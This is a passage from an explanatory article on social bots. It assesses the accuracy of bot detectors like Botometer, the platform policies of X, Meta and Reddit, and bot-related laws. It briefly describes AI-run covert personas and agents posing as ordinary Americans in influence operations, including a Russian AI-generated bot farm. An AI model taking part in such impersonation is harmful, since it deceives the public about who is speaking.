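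Changing the method can also unintentionally change the definition. If one operator runs the 40 covert personas in the invented sample and another runs the 30 sockpuppets, a group-level program could find both networks, even though only one is automated. It would probably miss the 60 feeds, which are unrelated to one another. It would count about 70 accounts, the number of false identities, whereas a perfect Botometer would count 150. Group methods can also catch real people who happen to share a network's posts, as probably happened with the peripheral accounts in the Syrian study.

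A platform could settle many of these cases from its own records, which show the internet address and device behind each login, the software that sends each post, and whether forty accounts signed up from the same phone. An operator can disguise some of this with residential proxies, but they cost money. Outsiders get only what the platform chooses to release. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) lists the user data that Twitter's interface returned, which included names, profile text, location, counts of followers and posts, the creation date, verification status and a sample tweet, but no internet addresses or login records.

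Platforms have decent reasons to keep such data private, since internet addresses can identify people, and operators would quickly learn what to hide. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) suggest another reason, that platforms may have an incentive to misrepresent how many bots they have. Without the data, outsiders can rarely check whether a detector is right.

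### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 5 per cent are bots, and a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of bots and 90 per cent of humans. It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 bots and wrongly flags 9,500 of the 95,000 humans, so only 32 per cent of its 14,000 flags are correct.

The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If $p$ is the share of accounts that are bots, $s$ is the share of bots that the detector catches and $f$ is the share of humans that it flags by mistake, then

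$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

A detector's precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, depends heavily on how common bots are in the data. Developers often test detectors on data in which about half the accounts are bots. A program with a precision of 90 per cent on such data would have a lower precision on a platform where bots are uncommon, so the test figure, though accurate, overstates how well the program would perform there.

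Counting the flags would suggest that 14 per cent of the accounts are bots, nearly three times the true share. It's possible to correct for this. If $q$ is the share of accounts that the detector flags, then

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

which here gives $(0.14 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.05$, the right answer. But the correction only works if the researcher knows the error rates on this particular population. If the detector really flags 12 per cent of humans and not 10, the same 14,000 flags imply that 2.6 per cent of the accounts are bots, and if it flags 8 per cent, they imply 7.3 per cent. A mistake of two percentage points in one error rate can nearly halve the estimate or raise it by almost half.

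Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested how well Botometer would work under realistic conditions. They deliberately chose easy cases, including members of the U.S. Congress and the German parliament, and bots that mostly identified themselves as bots. They added accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled, then weighted the sample so that 15 per cent of the accounts were bots. At the 0.76 threshold, 59 per cent of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed about 80 per cent of all the bots. When the only humans in the sample were German politicians, the share of flagged accounts that were bots fell to 24 per cent.

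These errors don't always inflate the count. In a population of 100,000 accounts with 15,000 bots, the figures for the full data imply about 5,100 flags, some 2,100 of them on humans. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report 5.1 per cent, about a third of the true share.

The 15 per cent figure may be unreliable. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser took it from *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), whose estimate, according to Gallwitz and Kreil, came from an earlier version of Botometer and was not checked by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test of Botometer therefore relies on an estimate from Botometer itself. If the true share of bots is lower, though, their criticism of the tool is stronger. With the same error rates and only 5 per cent bots, about 30 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

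### Checking the flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in real research. They first looked at Keller and Klinger's study of German party followers, which had reported that 9.9 per cent were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil scored 521,991 followers of the same seven parties, using the same 0.76 threshold, and 51.8 per cent came out as bots.

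Researchers closely examined 109 accounts, taking every 2,500th from the flagged list, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, and Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum. Many others had been inactive for months or years. Six had posted from a game app, such as a billiards game that rewards players for tweeting their scores.

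Gallwitz and Kreil's second case was a study of vaccine-related tweets by Dunn and colleagues, which had scored about 5.1 million accounts and counted 197,971 as bots. Dunn shared the list, which few researchers had been willing to do. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 accounts from it, 11 of which no longer existed. They judged that 116 of the other 121 belonged to humans or organisations and showed no signs of automation. These included a trauma surgeon, a medical student in Rwanda and an agricultural newspaper in Wisconsin. At least two were in the data because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. The remaining five used some automation, but none of them spread criticism of vaccines.

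The vaccine case illustrates the base-rate problem. If about 190,000 of the flags were wrong, Botometer misclassified only 3.7 per cent of the accounts it scored, yet nearly all of its flags were false because so few of those accounts were bots. Dunn and colleagues had concluded that bots played a limited role in spreading vaccine-critical tweets, and the hand check supports that conclusion.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that a classifier needs some assumption, explicit or not, about how common bots are before it can decide whether an account is one, yet this is what the researcher wants to measure. Researchers who expect many bots can choose a low threshold and find many. In Gallwitz and Kreil's example of the party followers, lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the share of accounts classified as bots from 51.8 to 67 per cent.

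This is a good objection to counting raw flags. But the correction above works even when a detector's scores for bots and humans overlap a good deal, so they go too far in saying that a reliable estimate needs scores that hardly overlap. The correction does need error rates measured on the same population, which researchers get by checking a sample by hand. Their practical advice therefore still holds, though the problem is less circular than they suggest.

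They overreach most in their conclusions. They write that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties is zero. But finding none in a sample of 109 is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with up to about 2.7 per cent of the flagged accounts being bots, or roughly 7,300 accounts. The sample also can't rule out bots that Botometer scored as human. Their statement that nobody had produced a credible example of a malicious social bot was doubtful even in 2022, and it looks worse now that U.S. officials have described Iranian AI agents posing as ordinary Americans.

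### Simple questions that beat the benchmark

Hays and colleagues examined the labelled datasets that researchers use to train and test bot detectors. To find out why detectors get nearly perfect results on some of these datasets, they tried replacing the detectors with decision trees of at most four levels.

In one of the most widely used datasets, checking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to classify 98 per cent of accounts correctly. The human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, so all of them had used the word. In another dataset, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82 per cent accuracy, five points below the best program. The dataset's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

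Hays and colleagues next trained a random forest on all the datasets but one and tried it on the one left out, to see whether what it learned from some datasets helped with another. In six of ten cases, its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on bots and on humans, was between 52 and 57 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The clear successes came on datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The programs had mostly learned how each research team gathered its accounts.

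Katyal's detector, published in 2026, uses account details such as age, followers and verification, and ignores what accounts post, which language models can now write. On 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts it reached an AUC of 0.977, meaning that a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human 97.7 per cent of the time. A detector that used only text reached 0.830.

But 46 per cent of the humans in Katyal's data were verified, compared with 0.35 per cent of accounts in Elmas's much larger sample of accounts tweeting between 2020 and 2023. Katyal reports an average of nearly 10,000 followers for humans and about 175 for bots, while the median account in Elmas's sample had 154. A detector trained on humans this prominent and on bots may well mistake an ordinary user for a bot. It would also have trouble with the fox8 network, because most accounts in it were more than seven years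 old, which is older than Katyal's average human.

### Did the critics use the wrong definition?

Cresci and colleagues answered both groups of critics. Two members of Cresci's team helped build Botometer, and his group collected the dataset with the earthquake tweets, so they aren't neutral. But several of their objections are good.

Their most important charge is that the critics judged Botometer by a definition it doesn't use. Botometer counts any automation, while Gallwitz and Kreil looked for accounts that pretend to be human and that a malicious operator controls. In the invented sample, a perfect detector of automation would flag 150 accounts. A critic who accepted only the 40 covert personas as bots would call the other 110 flags false and calculate a precision of 27 per cent.

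The charge is right in principle. Gallwitz and Kreil do count some automation as human behaviour, including a party branch that cross-posted from Facebook and Instagram and the players whose game posted for them. They wrote that the exact definition wouldn't matter for their purposes, but it does matter for some accounts.

However, the difference in definition is far too small to explain their results. Among the 109 party followers, they mention about eight that posted through another app. Counting all eight as bots raises precision from 0 to about 7 per cent. In the vaccine sample, counting all five automated accounts as bots gives a precision of 4 per cent. Even if the 11 deleted accounts were also bots, 116 of the 132 accounts (88 per cent) would still be human.

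In principle, the criticism applies more strongly to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, because they define bots as fully automated accounts. Botometer's developers had suggested that some of the German politicians it flagged might have used partial automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found one who did, by automatically copying her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had stopped tweeting. Cresci and colleagues make a similar argument about Gallwitz and Kreil's tests on members of Congress and Nobel laureates, whose staff often use special software to manage their accounts. It's a fair point that these accounts aren't typical of Twitter, but the check on the German politicians suggests that automation wasn't the main reason for the errors.

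Another objection does weaken the replication of the German study. Gallwitz and Kreil used a different version of Botometer and a different set of followers, and *Botometer 101* warns that scores from different versions are usually not comparable. The jump from 9.9 to 51.8 per cent may therefore have little to do with Keller and Klinger's original result, but it shows how much a published share of bots can depend on the program's version.

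Cresci and colleagues also object that the hand check covered only 0.04 per cent of the flagged accounts. This is a weak objection, because a sample's reliability depends mainly on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the whole list. They then quote Gallwitz and Kreil as denying that there was a single bot in "[Keller and Klinger's] list". The bracketed words are an insertion, and the original sentence was about Gallwitz and Kreil's own 109 accounts.

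The reply to Hays and colleagues is weaker. Cresci and colleagues object that the one-question rules are unrealistic as detectors because they use information, such as verification, that had already determined the labels. But Hays and colleagues built the rules to reveal this kind of leak and say outright that they aren't meant as useful detectors, so the objection more or less restates their finding. Cresci and colleagues also list Hays and colleagues among those who think bot detection is solved, although Hays and colleagues describe that impression only to argue against it.

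Cresci and colleagues are right that Hays's team tested only supervised, account-level methods, so the results don't apply to group-level ones. They also argue that better datasets may not be possible, because bots come in networks that behave differently and researchers can't draw a random sample from networks they haven't found. This seems correct, but it supports the conclusion that a detector's score on known bots poorly predicts its performance on unknown ones.

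Cresci and colleagues defend the field by pointing out that platforms have used some researchers' detectors and removed accounts that studies identified. These successes, which include fox8, show that researchers can find particular networks and give evidence that others can check. Estimating what share of a platform's users are bots is much harder, and on that question the critics have the better case.

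### Detection after the data closed

Most of this dispute concerns research that has become hard to do. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for researchers in 2023. According to Elmas, people still ran about 520 checks a day on Botometer's website that June, but none by early July. The team revived the service in 2024 as Botometer X, which stores scores based on data collected before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API* (2024). It can also calculate a new score if the user supplies the data, as Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* explains, but that data is now hard to obtain.

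Reddit restricted free access too, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers had used to follow Facebook and Instagram. The European Union requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, but Cresci and colleagues say the resulting programmes are much more limited than the old access and have opaque application procedures.

One response is to use old data, as Katyal did with accounts from before 2018. Katyal also wanted to test the detector on a larger labelled collection but couldn't complete the application for access in time, and used a public sample of 100 unlabelled accounts instead.

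Elmas studied the people who had used Botometer. Its logs from September 2020 to June 2023 record 250 million queries, nearly all from researchers' scripts. Elmas removed those, leaving about 1.2 million checks by people who were apparently curious about an account. The accounts they checked had a median age of 1,418 days, against 728 for Twitter users in general, and were hardly more likely to have the automatic name-and-digits username that people associate with bots. Accounts that many people checked had higher bot scores, and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. The study can't show how many of the checked accounts were bots, but that isn't needed to learn which accounts people suspect.

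Other researchers have moved to Mastodon and Bluesky, which still let outsiders collect data. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers downloaded Bluesky's entire directory of 66.9 million identities. Researchers can therefore know exactly how many accounts exist on Bluesky, which nobody outside X can know about X. But *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) cites a finding that rivals to X such as these each reach 2 per cent of people or fewer for news, so an operator who wants to influence an election will probably go elsewhere. These platforms also lack a reliable set of labelled bots.

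Researchers can still collect a sample from a closed platform and apply simple rules to it. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) collected a nearly complete set of the videos posted in one hour. The researchers had no public bot detector for TikTok and no reason to think that one built for Twitter would work there, so they looked for accounts that posted faster than people plausibly could. They found 46 accounts that posted more than 100 videos each, and the five busiest posted between 1,500 and 6,000. Another 831 accounts commented more often than once every three seconds on average, mostly with nothing but emojis. The researchers treat these counts as a rough lower bound, since the method would miss a bot that posts twice a day.

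Group-level work has also spread beyond Twitter, and Elmas lists studies from 2026 on messaging services and on coordinated accounts on video platforms. These methods suit present conditions better because they don't depend on how each post is worded. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors are more than 98 per cent accurate on traditional bots, but that bots become harder to tell from people as their language models improve. If 5 per cent of accounts were bots, even a detector that correctly classified 98 per cent of both bots and humans would be wrong about 28 per cent of the accounts it flagged.

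### "More than half of web traffic"

The most quoted number about bots measures web traffic, not accounts. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) attributes more than 53 per cent of all web traffic in 2025 to automated programs, up from 51 per cent in 2024. Imperva sells protection against bots, so it has some interest in a large number. It counts as bots search engine crawlers, scripts that check prices, programs that try stolen passwords, and AI agents that fetch information for their users. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* repeats the share that Imperva's report classes as malicious, which is also a share of traffic.

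Bots' share of traffic can be very different from their share of accounts. Suppose a shop's website receives 1,000 requests in an hour, 470 from 470 customers and 530 from one program that compares prices. Bots then make up 53 per cent of the traffic but only one in 471 of the visitors. The program has no profile or followers, and it writes nothing that people read. It also needn't run on an infected machine, though some automated traffic does come from infected devices and residential proxies.

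*BotGraph* (2019), a paper on detecting web bots, gives a similar figure for 2016, 51.8 per cent, and separates social bots, which target social networks and need to log in, from web bots, which visit ordinary sites and usually have no account for a detector to examine. Some papers are less careful. *Web Robot Detection in Academic Publishing* (2017) uses the same figure appropriately, to introduce a study of crawlers, but soon adds that social bots spread rumours. Radivojevic and colleagues open a section called "Bots on Social Media" with the claim that bots produce around half of internet traffic, and in the next paragraph turn to bots that influence elections. A reader could easily conclude that half the accounts in a political discussion are fake.

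Estimates that do concern social bots can also change meaning as people repeat them. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* reports that between 9 and 15 per cent of "social media accounts" are bots, which it equates to 48 million Twitter accounts. The upper figure is the same 15 per cent that came from an early version of Botometer, which scored only Twitter accounts, so it doesn't measure bots on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok.

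## What do platforms and laws treat as a bot problem?

Platforms mainly look at whether an operator has permission to automate and is honest about who is behind the accounts, while criminal courts mainly look at whether somebody broke into a machine. Few of the people who write platform rules and laws use the definitions of a bot that researchers debate. An odd definition can skew a researcher's estimate of how common bots are, but it can also lead a platform to delete real people's accounts or a legislature to leave a deceptive campaign legal.

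### X allows bots, within limits

X, which was Twitter until 2023, has never banned automation. Its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, encourage developers to build programs that post useful information, for example from weather data. Programs may also post or repost for entertainment. The rules forbid them to like posts, follow people in bulk or post automatically about trending topics.

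X sets tighter limits on automated replies. A program may reply only to people who have shown that they want to hear from it, for example by mentioning its account. Following the account isn't enough. The program may reply only once per interaction and must let people opt out. Any operator that uses AI to write the replies needs X's written approval in advance. Advertisers, publishers and brands also need approval for auto-reply campaigns that don't use AI.

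Developers must also use X's official programming interface. An operator who scripts the website in a browser risks permanent suspension, even if the posts are harmless. If the choir director in the earlier example let her AI assistant answer people on X through her browser, she would break this rule, even though she had agreed to everything and used her own name.

X requires an app that acts through other people's accounts to get their express consent to each type of automated action. Linking an account to the app isn't enough. The consent test for malware botnets is similar, but it applies to the use of people's computers rather than their accounts.

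X's *Authenticity* (2025) forbids fake personas, impersonation, using several accounts to boost the same content, and automation that breaks X's developer policy. X allows pseudonyms and lets people run up to ten accounts for different purposes, so a false name breaks the rules only if the operator uses the invented identity to deceive or disrupt. The rules on duplicate posts and flooding hashtags apply to people as well as software, so the Syrian network would have broken them even if people had typed every tweet.

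Account holders can also be victims under this policy. X prohibits taking over someone's account and lists malware that collects passwords as one way this happens.

Operators can declare their bots. According to X's *About automated account labels*, a label under the profile name shows that software runs the account and links to the account of the person responsible. The page still describes the feature as a test. It cites X's automation rules as requiring the label, but the April 2026 version of those rules doesn't mention labels. The requirement does appear in a checklist for developers in X's *Developer Agreement*, but an honest developer could easily miss it.

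### Meta looks for networks, Reddit for undeclared software

The *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prohibits networks of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups run by the same people to deceive Meta or its users, or to evade enforcement. The policy applies whatever the content or ideology. Meta calls the activity coordinated inauthentic behaviour when the people behind a network are hostile actors who use false identities in sophisticated ways.

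This definition doesn't mention automation. It covers both an office of paid trolls and a set of fully automated personas, but not a weather feed. It therefore avoids the trouble that software-based definitions have with the Internet Research Agency, whose employees typed their own posts.

Deciding what counts as inauthentic is difficult. In 2018 Facebook defined coordinated inauthentic behaviour as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Meta now defines it as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre. A hundred real people who secretly posted links on a schedule to make a website look popular might have met the older definition but probably don't meet the newer one. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, conclude that the narrower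 definition allows activity that Meta once classed this way to remain on the platform. The supporters who post AI-written messages from their own verified accounts would also fall outside it.

Reddit focuses on disclosing which accounts are automated. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the policy on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get an "[App]" label, which Reddit began to show on profiles on 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit still removes spam bots.

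Reddit may also ask an account to verify that a person runs it if its behaviour looks automated, for instance because it posts too fast. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non human accounts* quotes the company's aim that users should "know when you're talking to a person and when you're not". This aim covers only half of the imitation criterion, because Reddit does not object to a bot that writes like a person as long as the bot carries the label.

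### Why Twitter's 5 per cent was not a count of bots

Much of the public argument about bots on X goes back to a sentence in Twitter's financial reports. In the first quarter of 2022 the company estimated that "false or spam accounts" made up fewer than 5 per cent of its 229 million monetizable daily active users, which allows for up to about 11 million accounts. Elon Musk agreed in April to buy Twitter for $44 billion, declared the deal on hold in May until he saw support for the 5 per cent estimate, and tried to withdraw in July. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase.

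This dispute concerned "false or spam" accounts, which are a different category from bots, although people on both sides called it a dispute about bots. The category includes a person who types scam messages all day but excludes a weather feed, which is a bot but neither false nor spam. Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, tweeted that the most advanced spam campaigns combine coordinated people with automation, and that some accounts that look fake belong to real people.

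The estimate also covered only accounts that had got past Twitter's defences. Agrawal wrote that the company suspended more than half a million spam accounts a day, many before anyone saw them. To estimate how many remained, employees reviewed randomly chosen accounts of monetizable users, using public posts and private data such as internet addresses and phone numbers.

Musk's lawyers complained that the reviewers checked only about 100 accounts a day. The objection was weak, because that is about 9,000 accounts a quarter, and a random sample of that size estimates a share of 5 per cent to within about half a percentage point. The reviewers' judgement was a more serious problem, because a persona that fooled them would have counted as a real user, however large the sample. Twitter warned investors that the estimate involved significant judgement and might be too low.

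Musk's own figures had worse problems. His lawyers ran Botometer, the detection program whose errors the previous section described, and reported that a third of visible accounts were false or spam. Twitter replied that Botometer had rated Musk's account as very likely a bot earlier in the year. Botometer looks for automation, so even without mistakes it couldn't have tested a claim about false or spam accounts. Two analytics firms that Musk hired later put the share of fake accounts at 11 and 5.3 per cent, and the second figure is close to Twitter's.

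Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before the trial, so no court ever decided what counted as false or spam.

### What X acted against in 2026

X announced three measures in the second half of 2026, and each targeted something different.

In July X removed 42,000 accounts because they used chatbots to reply to people automatically. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, objecting to the use of AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop". Ngugi's *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* (2026) reports that most of the accounts were trying to build an audience and had no political message. Cryptocurrency projects had rewarded accounts with tokens for posting under popular conversations, and this activity fell sharply after the removal.

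Bier's reason goes further than X's written rules, which permit an AI reply bot without any human in the loop if X has approved it. It also doesn't cover someone who asks a chatbot for fifty bland replies and pastes them in by hand, because that person is a human in the loop, even though readers get the same fifty replies. The 42,000 accounts were a small part of the more than 1.7 million bot accounts that Ngugi reports X had removed since January.

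In late August X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts, which it suspected were Chinese. It highlighted 200 that were posting about the electricity used by AI data centres in the United States, blaming the centres for rising household bills and strain on the power grid. The case made news because of the accounts' suspected nationality and their subject, but X objected to them because they were inauthentic. It said they were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", as quoted in TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, and did not call their opinions false.

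X published very little evidence. It did not identify the operator, explain the link to China or disclose what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. It gave no indication of how much of the accounts' activity was automated, and people also use "bot farm" for rooms of workers with phones.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs a centre at Clemson University that studies online disinformation, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). Linvill called the affair a "non-story". His search covered one hashtag and found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so the rest may have done better. But X's announcement had 3.2 million views, and on this evidence it brought the campaign far more attention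 than the accounts had attracted.

In October, X introduced a "liveness check" for profiles that its systems flag as possible bots. X asks these users to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint readers. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reports that users will soon be able to wave a hand at the camera instead.

The check establishes only that a person is present. A paid troll passes it, and so might the operator of an AI agent who picks up the phone when the request arrives and then lets the agent carry on. The criminals behind Koobface got around such tests by getting people at infected computers to solve puzzles for them. An operator with ten thousand accounts would still need many people willing to show their faces, so the check probably does much more to limit large operations than to prevent deception.

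### Mistakes that follow from each rule

A platform that targets automation will remove some helpful bots. In 2017 the journalist Yair Rosenberg and the programmer Neal Chandra built ImpostorBuster, a Twitter bot that exposed white supremacists who posed as Jews and members of other minorities. When an impostor joined a conversation, the bot replied to warn the other participants. By Rosenberg's account, the impostors reported the bot in large numbers, and Twitter suspended it that December because of complaints about its unsolicited replies.

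Twitter had some basis for acting against ImpostorBuster, which sent automated replies to people who hadn't asked for them. That would still break X's current rules. An exception for bots that warn people about liars would be hard to write, since a spammer could claim it too. But the impostors were doing what most people mean when they complain about bots, and if they typed their own posts, a rule about automation wouldn't apply to them. Twitter would have had to enforce its rule against impersonation instead.

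Platforms also remove or hide real people. In 2026 the programmer and essayist Paul Graham got 59 replies to a post, and X hid 34 of them as probable spam. Ngugi reports that Bier looked into it and said 95 per cent of the hidden replies came from language-model bots. If that is right, X was wrong about only one or two of the 34. But bots had swarmed this post. Under a post with mostly human replies, a much larger share of the replies the same filter hid could well be human, for the same reason that detectors flag mostly humans when bots are rare.

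In 2026, Meta's users reported wrongful bans, though Meta had not accused them of being bots. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta flagged the accounts for fraud and deception in March, then rejected her appeal a week later and refused further review. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking for explanations and for human review of appeals.

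Meta's spokesman replied that its new AI tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts reporters asked about. Without a baseline, the percentage doesn't show how many mistakes Meta makes, and it doesn't help anyone whose appeal a machine has already rejected.

In one of the cases, hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth in New York. She then lost them over alleged child exploitation material, so Meta in effect punished the victim. A provider that finds an infected machine would normally warn its owner, as Livingood and colleagues advise, because the owner probably doesn't know about the infection. Platforms have the same reason to distinguish the owner of a stolen account from the thief, but an automated system that checks only an account's posts can't do this.

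Hand-run deception is the easiest to miss, partly because platforms publicise how many fake accounts they remove, which is the wrong measure for it. TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, about 960,000 a day. Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* ("A million banned bots a day, and no use"), notes that TikTok did not call them bots, since people run some of them. He contrasts the total with a network in Kazakhstan that had six profiles and nearly 493,000 followers. Its operators took over pages that were already popular and used them to criticise US foreign policy. A filter built to catch mass registration is not designed to detect a network of six accounts.

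### Infected machines and the criminal law

The law on infected machines is fairly settled, because it doesn't depend on how a bot is defined. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, as Torpig's operators did when they copied bank logins. The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment of a system's integrity, so infecting a machine can qualify even if the owner notices nothing. Damaging ten or more computers in a year makes the offence a felony, and every significant malware botnet exceeds that number.

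The Act protects both the owners of infected machines and the targets of attacks, who can also sue. A 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure allows a judge to issue a single warrant covering hacked computers in five or more federal court districts. Agents previously needed a warrant for each district.

The main international treaty on cybercrime is the Budapest Convention of 2001, which the United States and most European countries have joined. The treaty doesn't mention botnets, but in 2013 the committee of its member states published a guidance note explaining that the treaty's existing offences cover them. Infecting a machine is illegal access, changing its settings is data interference, flooding a website is system interference, and selling the malware is misuse of devices. The note describes a botnet as a network of computers infected with malicious software, so a group of fake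 profiles doesn't count as one.

The note also lists computer-related forgery, which comes closer to what social bots do. The treaty defines forgery as producing inauthentic data so that others will treat it as authentic "for legal purposes". That would cover a fake bank certificate but not an invented voter's opinion, because nobody relies on such an opinion for legal purposes.

EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish attacks on information systems, and its preamble explicitly targets people who create botnets by infecting a significant number of computers. The maximum sentence must be at least three years for interfering with a significant number of systems using a tool built for the purpose, and at least five if the attack causes serious damage or hits critical infrastructure. The directive also lets courts treat the misuse of a real person's data to win a third party's trust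 as an aggravating circumstance. This wouldn't cover an operator who invents a person, because that harms no one the directive would call a "rightful identity owner".

American courts have mostly refused to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, to fake accounts. Lori Drew had helped to deceive a 13-year-old neighbour through a fake profile on the social network MySpace, and in 2008 a jury convicted her of unauthorised access because the profile broke the site's terms. The judge overturned the verdict in 2009, partly because it would have made breaking any website's terms a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to create fake job-seekers to test websites for discrimination, a federal court held that breaking such terms was not a crime under the Act.

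This protection has a limit. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that Power Ventures had broken the law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop and had tried to block it. An operator who returns after a clear personal ban may therefore be in a much worse legal position than one who has only ignored the rules. Taking over someone's account is a separate case, because the operator uses another person's login.

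### Laws that require bots to identify themselves

Laws on automated accounts have mostly focused on disclosure. California's bot law, passed in 2018 and in effect since July 2019, defines a bot as an online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the operator also means to deceive the person about the content in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

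Almost every element of California's law limits what it covers. It applies only to accounts whose activity is "substantially all" automated, which excludes most cyborg accounts and paid trolls. A bot that lies about a war doesn't break the law unless it is also seeking votes or sales. The bland AI replies on X, posted to collect followers or tokens, might also fall outside it, depending on whether a court saw a commercial transaction in them. The law is narrow partly to protect free speech, since a broader ban would have reached anonymous political opinion. Platforms have no duty to find or remove bots, so the state has to identify operators who have taken care to stay hidden. California has made little visible use of the law.

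The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Union adopted in 2024, covers more ground with fewer conditions about intent. Article 50 has three duties that matter here:

- Providers, the companies or people who develop an AI system, must design it so that anyone who interacts with it directly learns that it is an AI system, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
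- Whoever uses AI to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to meet the duty to mark AI-generated content. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a shorter extension, to 2 December 2026. Neither version delayed the first duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

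Article 50 protects people from being deceived about what they are talking to, whatever the purpose. However, it applies to AI systems, and the Act excludes software that only executes rules written by people. It does not cover a 2012-style program that reposts headlines, so the Syrian network would have been legal under Article 50, as would many follower bots. The editorial exception probably also covers articles like those of the invented Iranian journalists, since a person placed them with outlets whose editors published them.

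| Account | X's rules | Meta's rule on inauthentic behaviour | California's bot law | Article 50, duty to inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled weather feed | Allowed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered if it follows fixed rules |
| Covert persona that software runs | Forbidden | Forbidden as part of a network | Covered if it deceives people to win sales or votes | Covered if an AI system answers people |
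| Activist whose script reposts allies | Allowed through the official interface | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Paid troll | Forbidden | Forbidden as part of a network | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hijacked account that a script runs | Forbidden | Depends on the network | Depends on what it posts | Covered only if an AI system answers people |

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires services with at least 45 million users in the Union to assess the risks they pose to society and take reasonable measures against them. These include the risk that people manipulate a service through "inauthentic use or automated exploitation", which covers both sockpuppets and bots. The act doesn't make it a crime to run such accounts.

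The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on fake reviews prohibits selling or buying fake signs of social media influence, such as followers or views, for commercial purposes if the seller or buyer knew or should have known they were fake. The definition of "fake" includes signs generated by bots, invented people and hijacked accounts. Follows like those the Linux/Moose botnet produced would count whether they fit one of these categories or all of them, so an investigator needn't establish how the operator made them. The rule protects customers and honest competitors, while the owners of the infected routers would have to rely on hacking law.

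### A bot farm with no infected machines

On 9 July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a social media bot farm run for the Russian government. Investigators had identified 968 accounts on X, many posing as Americans, that spread messages supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. The department said that a deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, led the development of the software behind the accounts, and that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later used it through a private organisation set up with the Kremlin's approval. The software used AI to invent personas and could post and repost in their names.

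These accounts were social bots by every definition discussed so far. But the operators hadn't broken into anyone's computer, and no federal law forbids using a fake American persona to praise Vladimir Putin. Investigators instead followed the email addresses. The operators needed an address for each X account to receive the verification code, and they created these addresses on mail servers using two internet domains bought from an American company.

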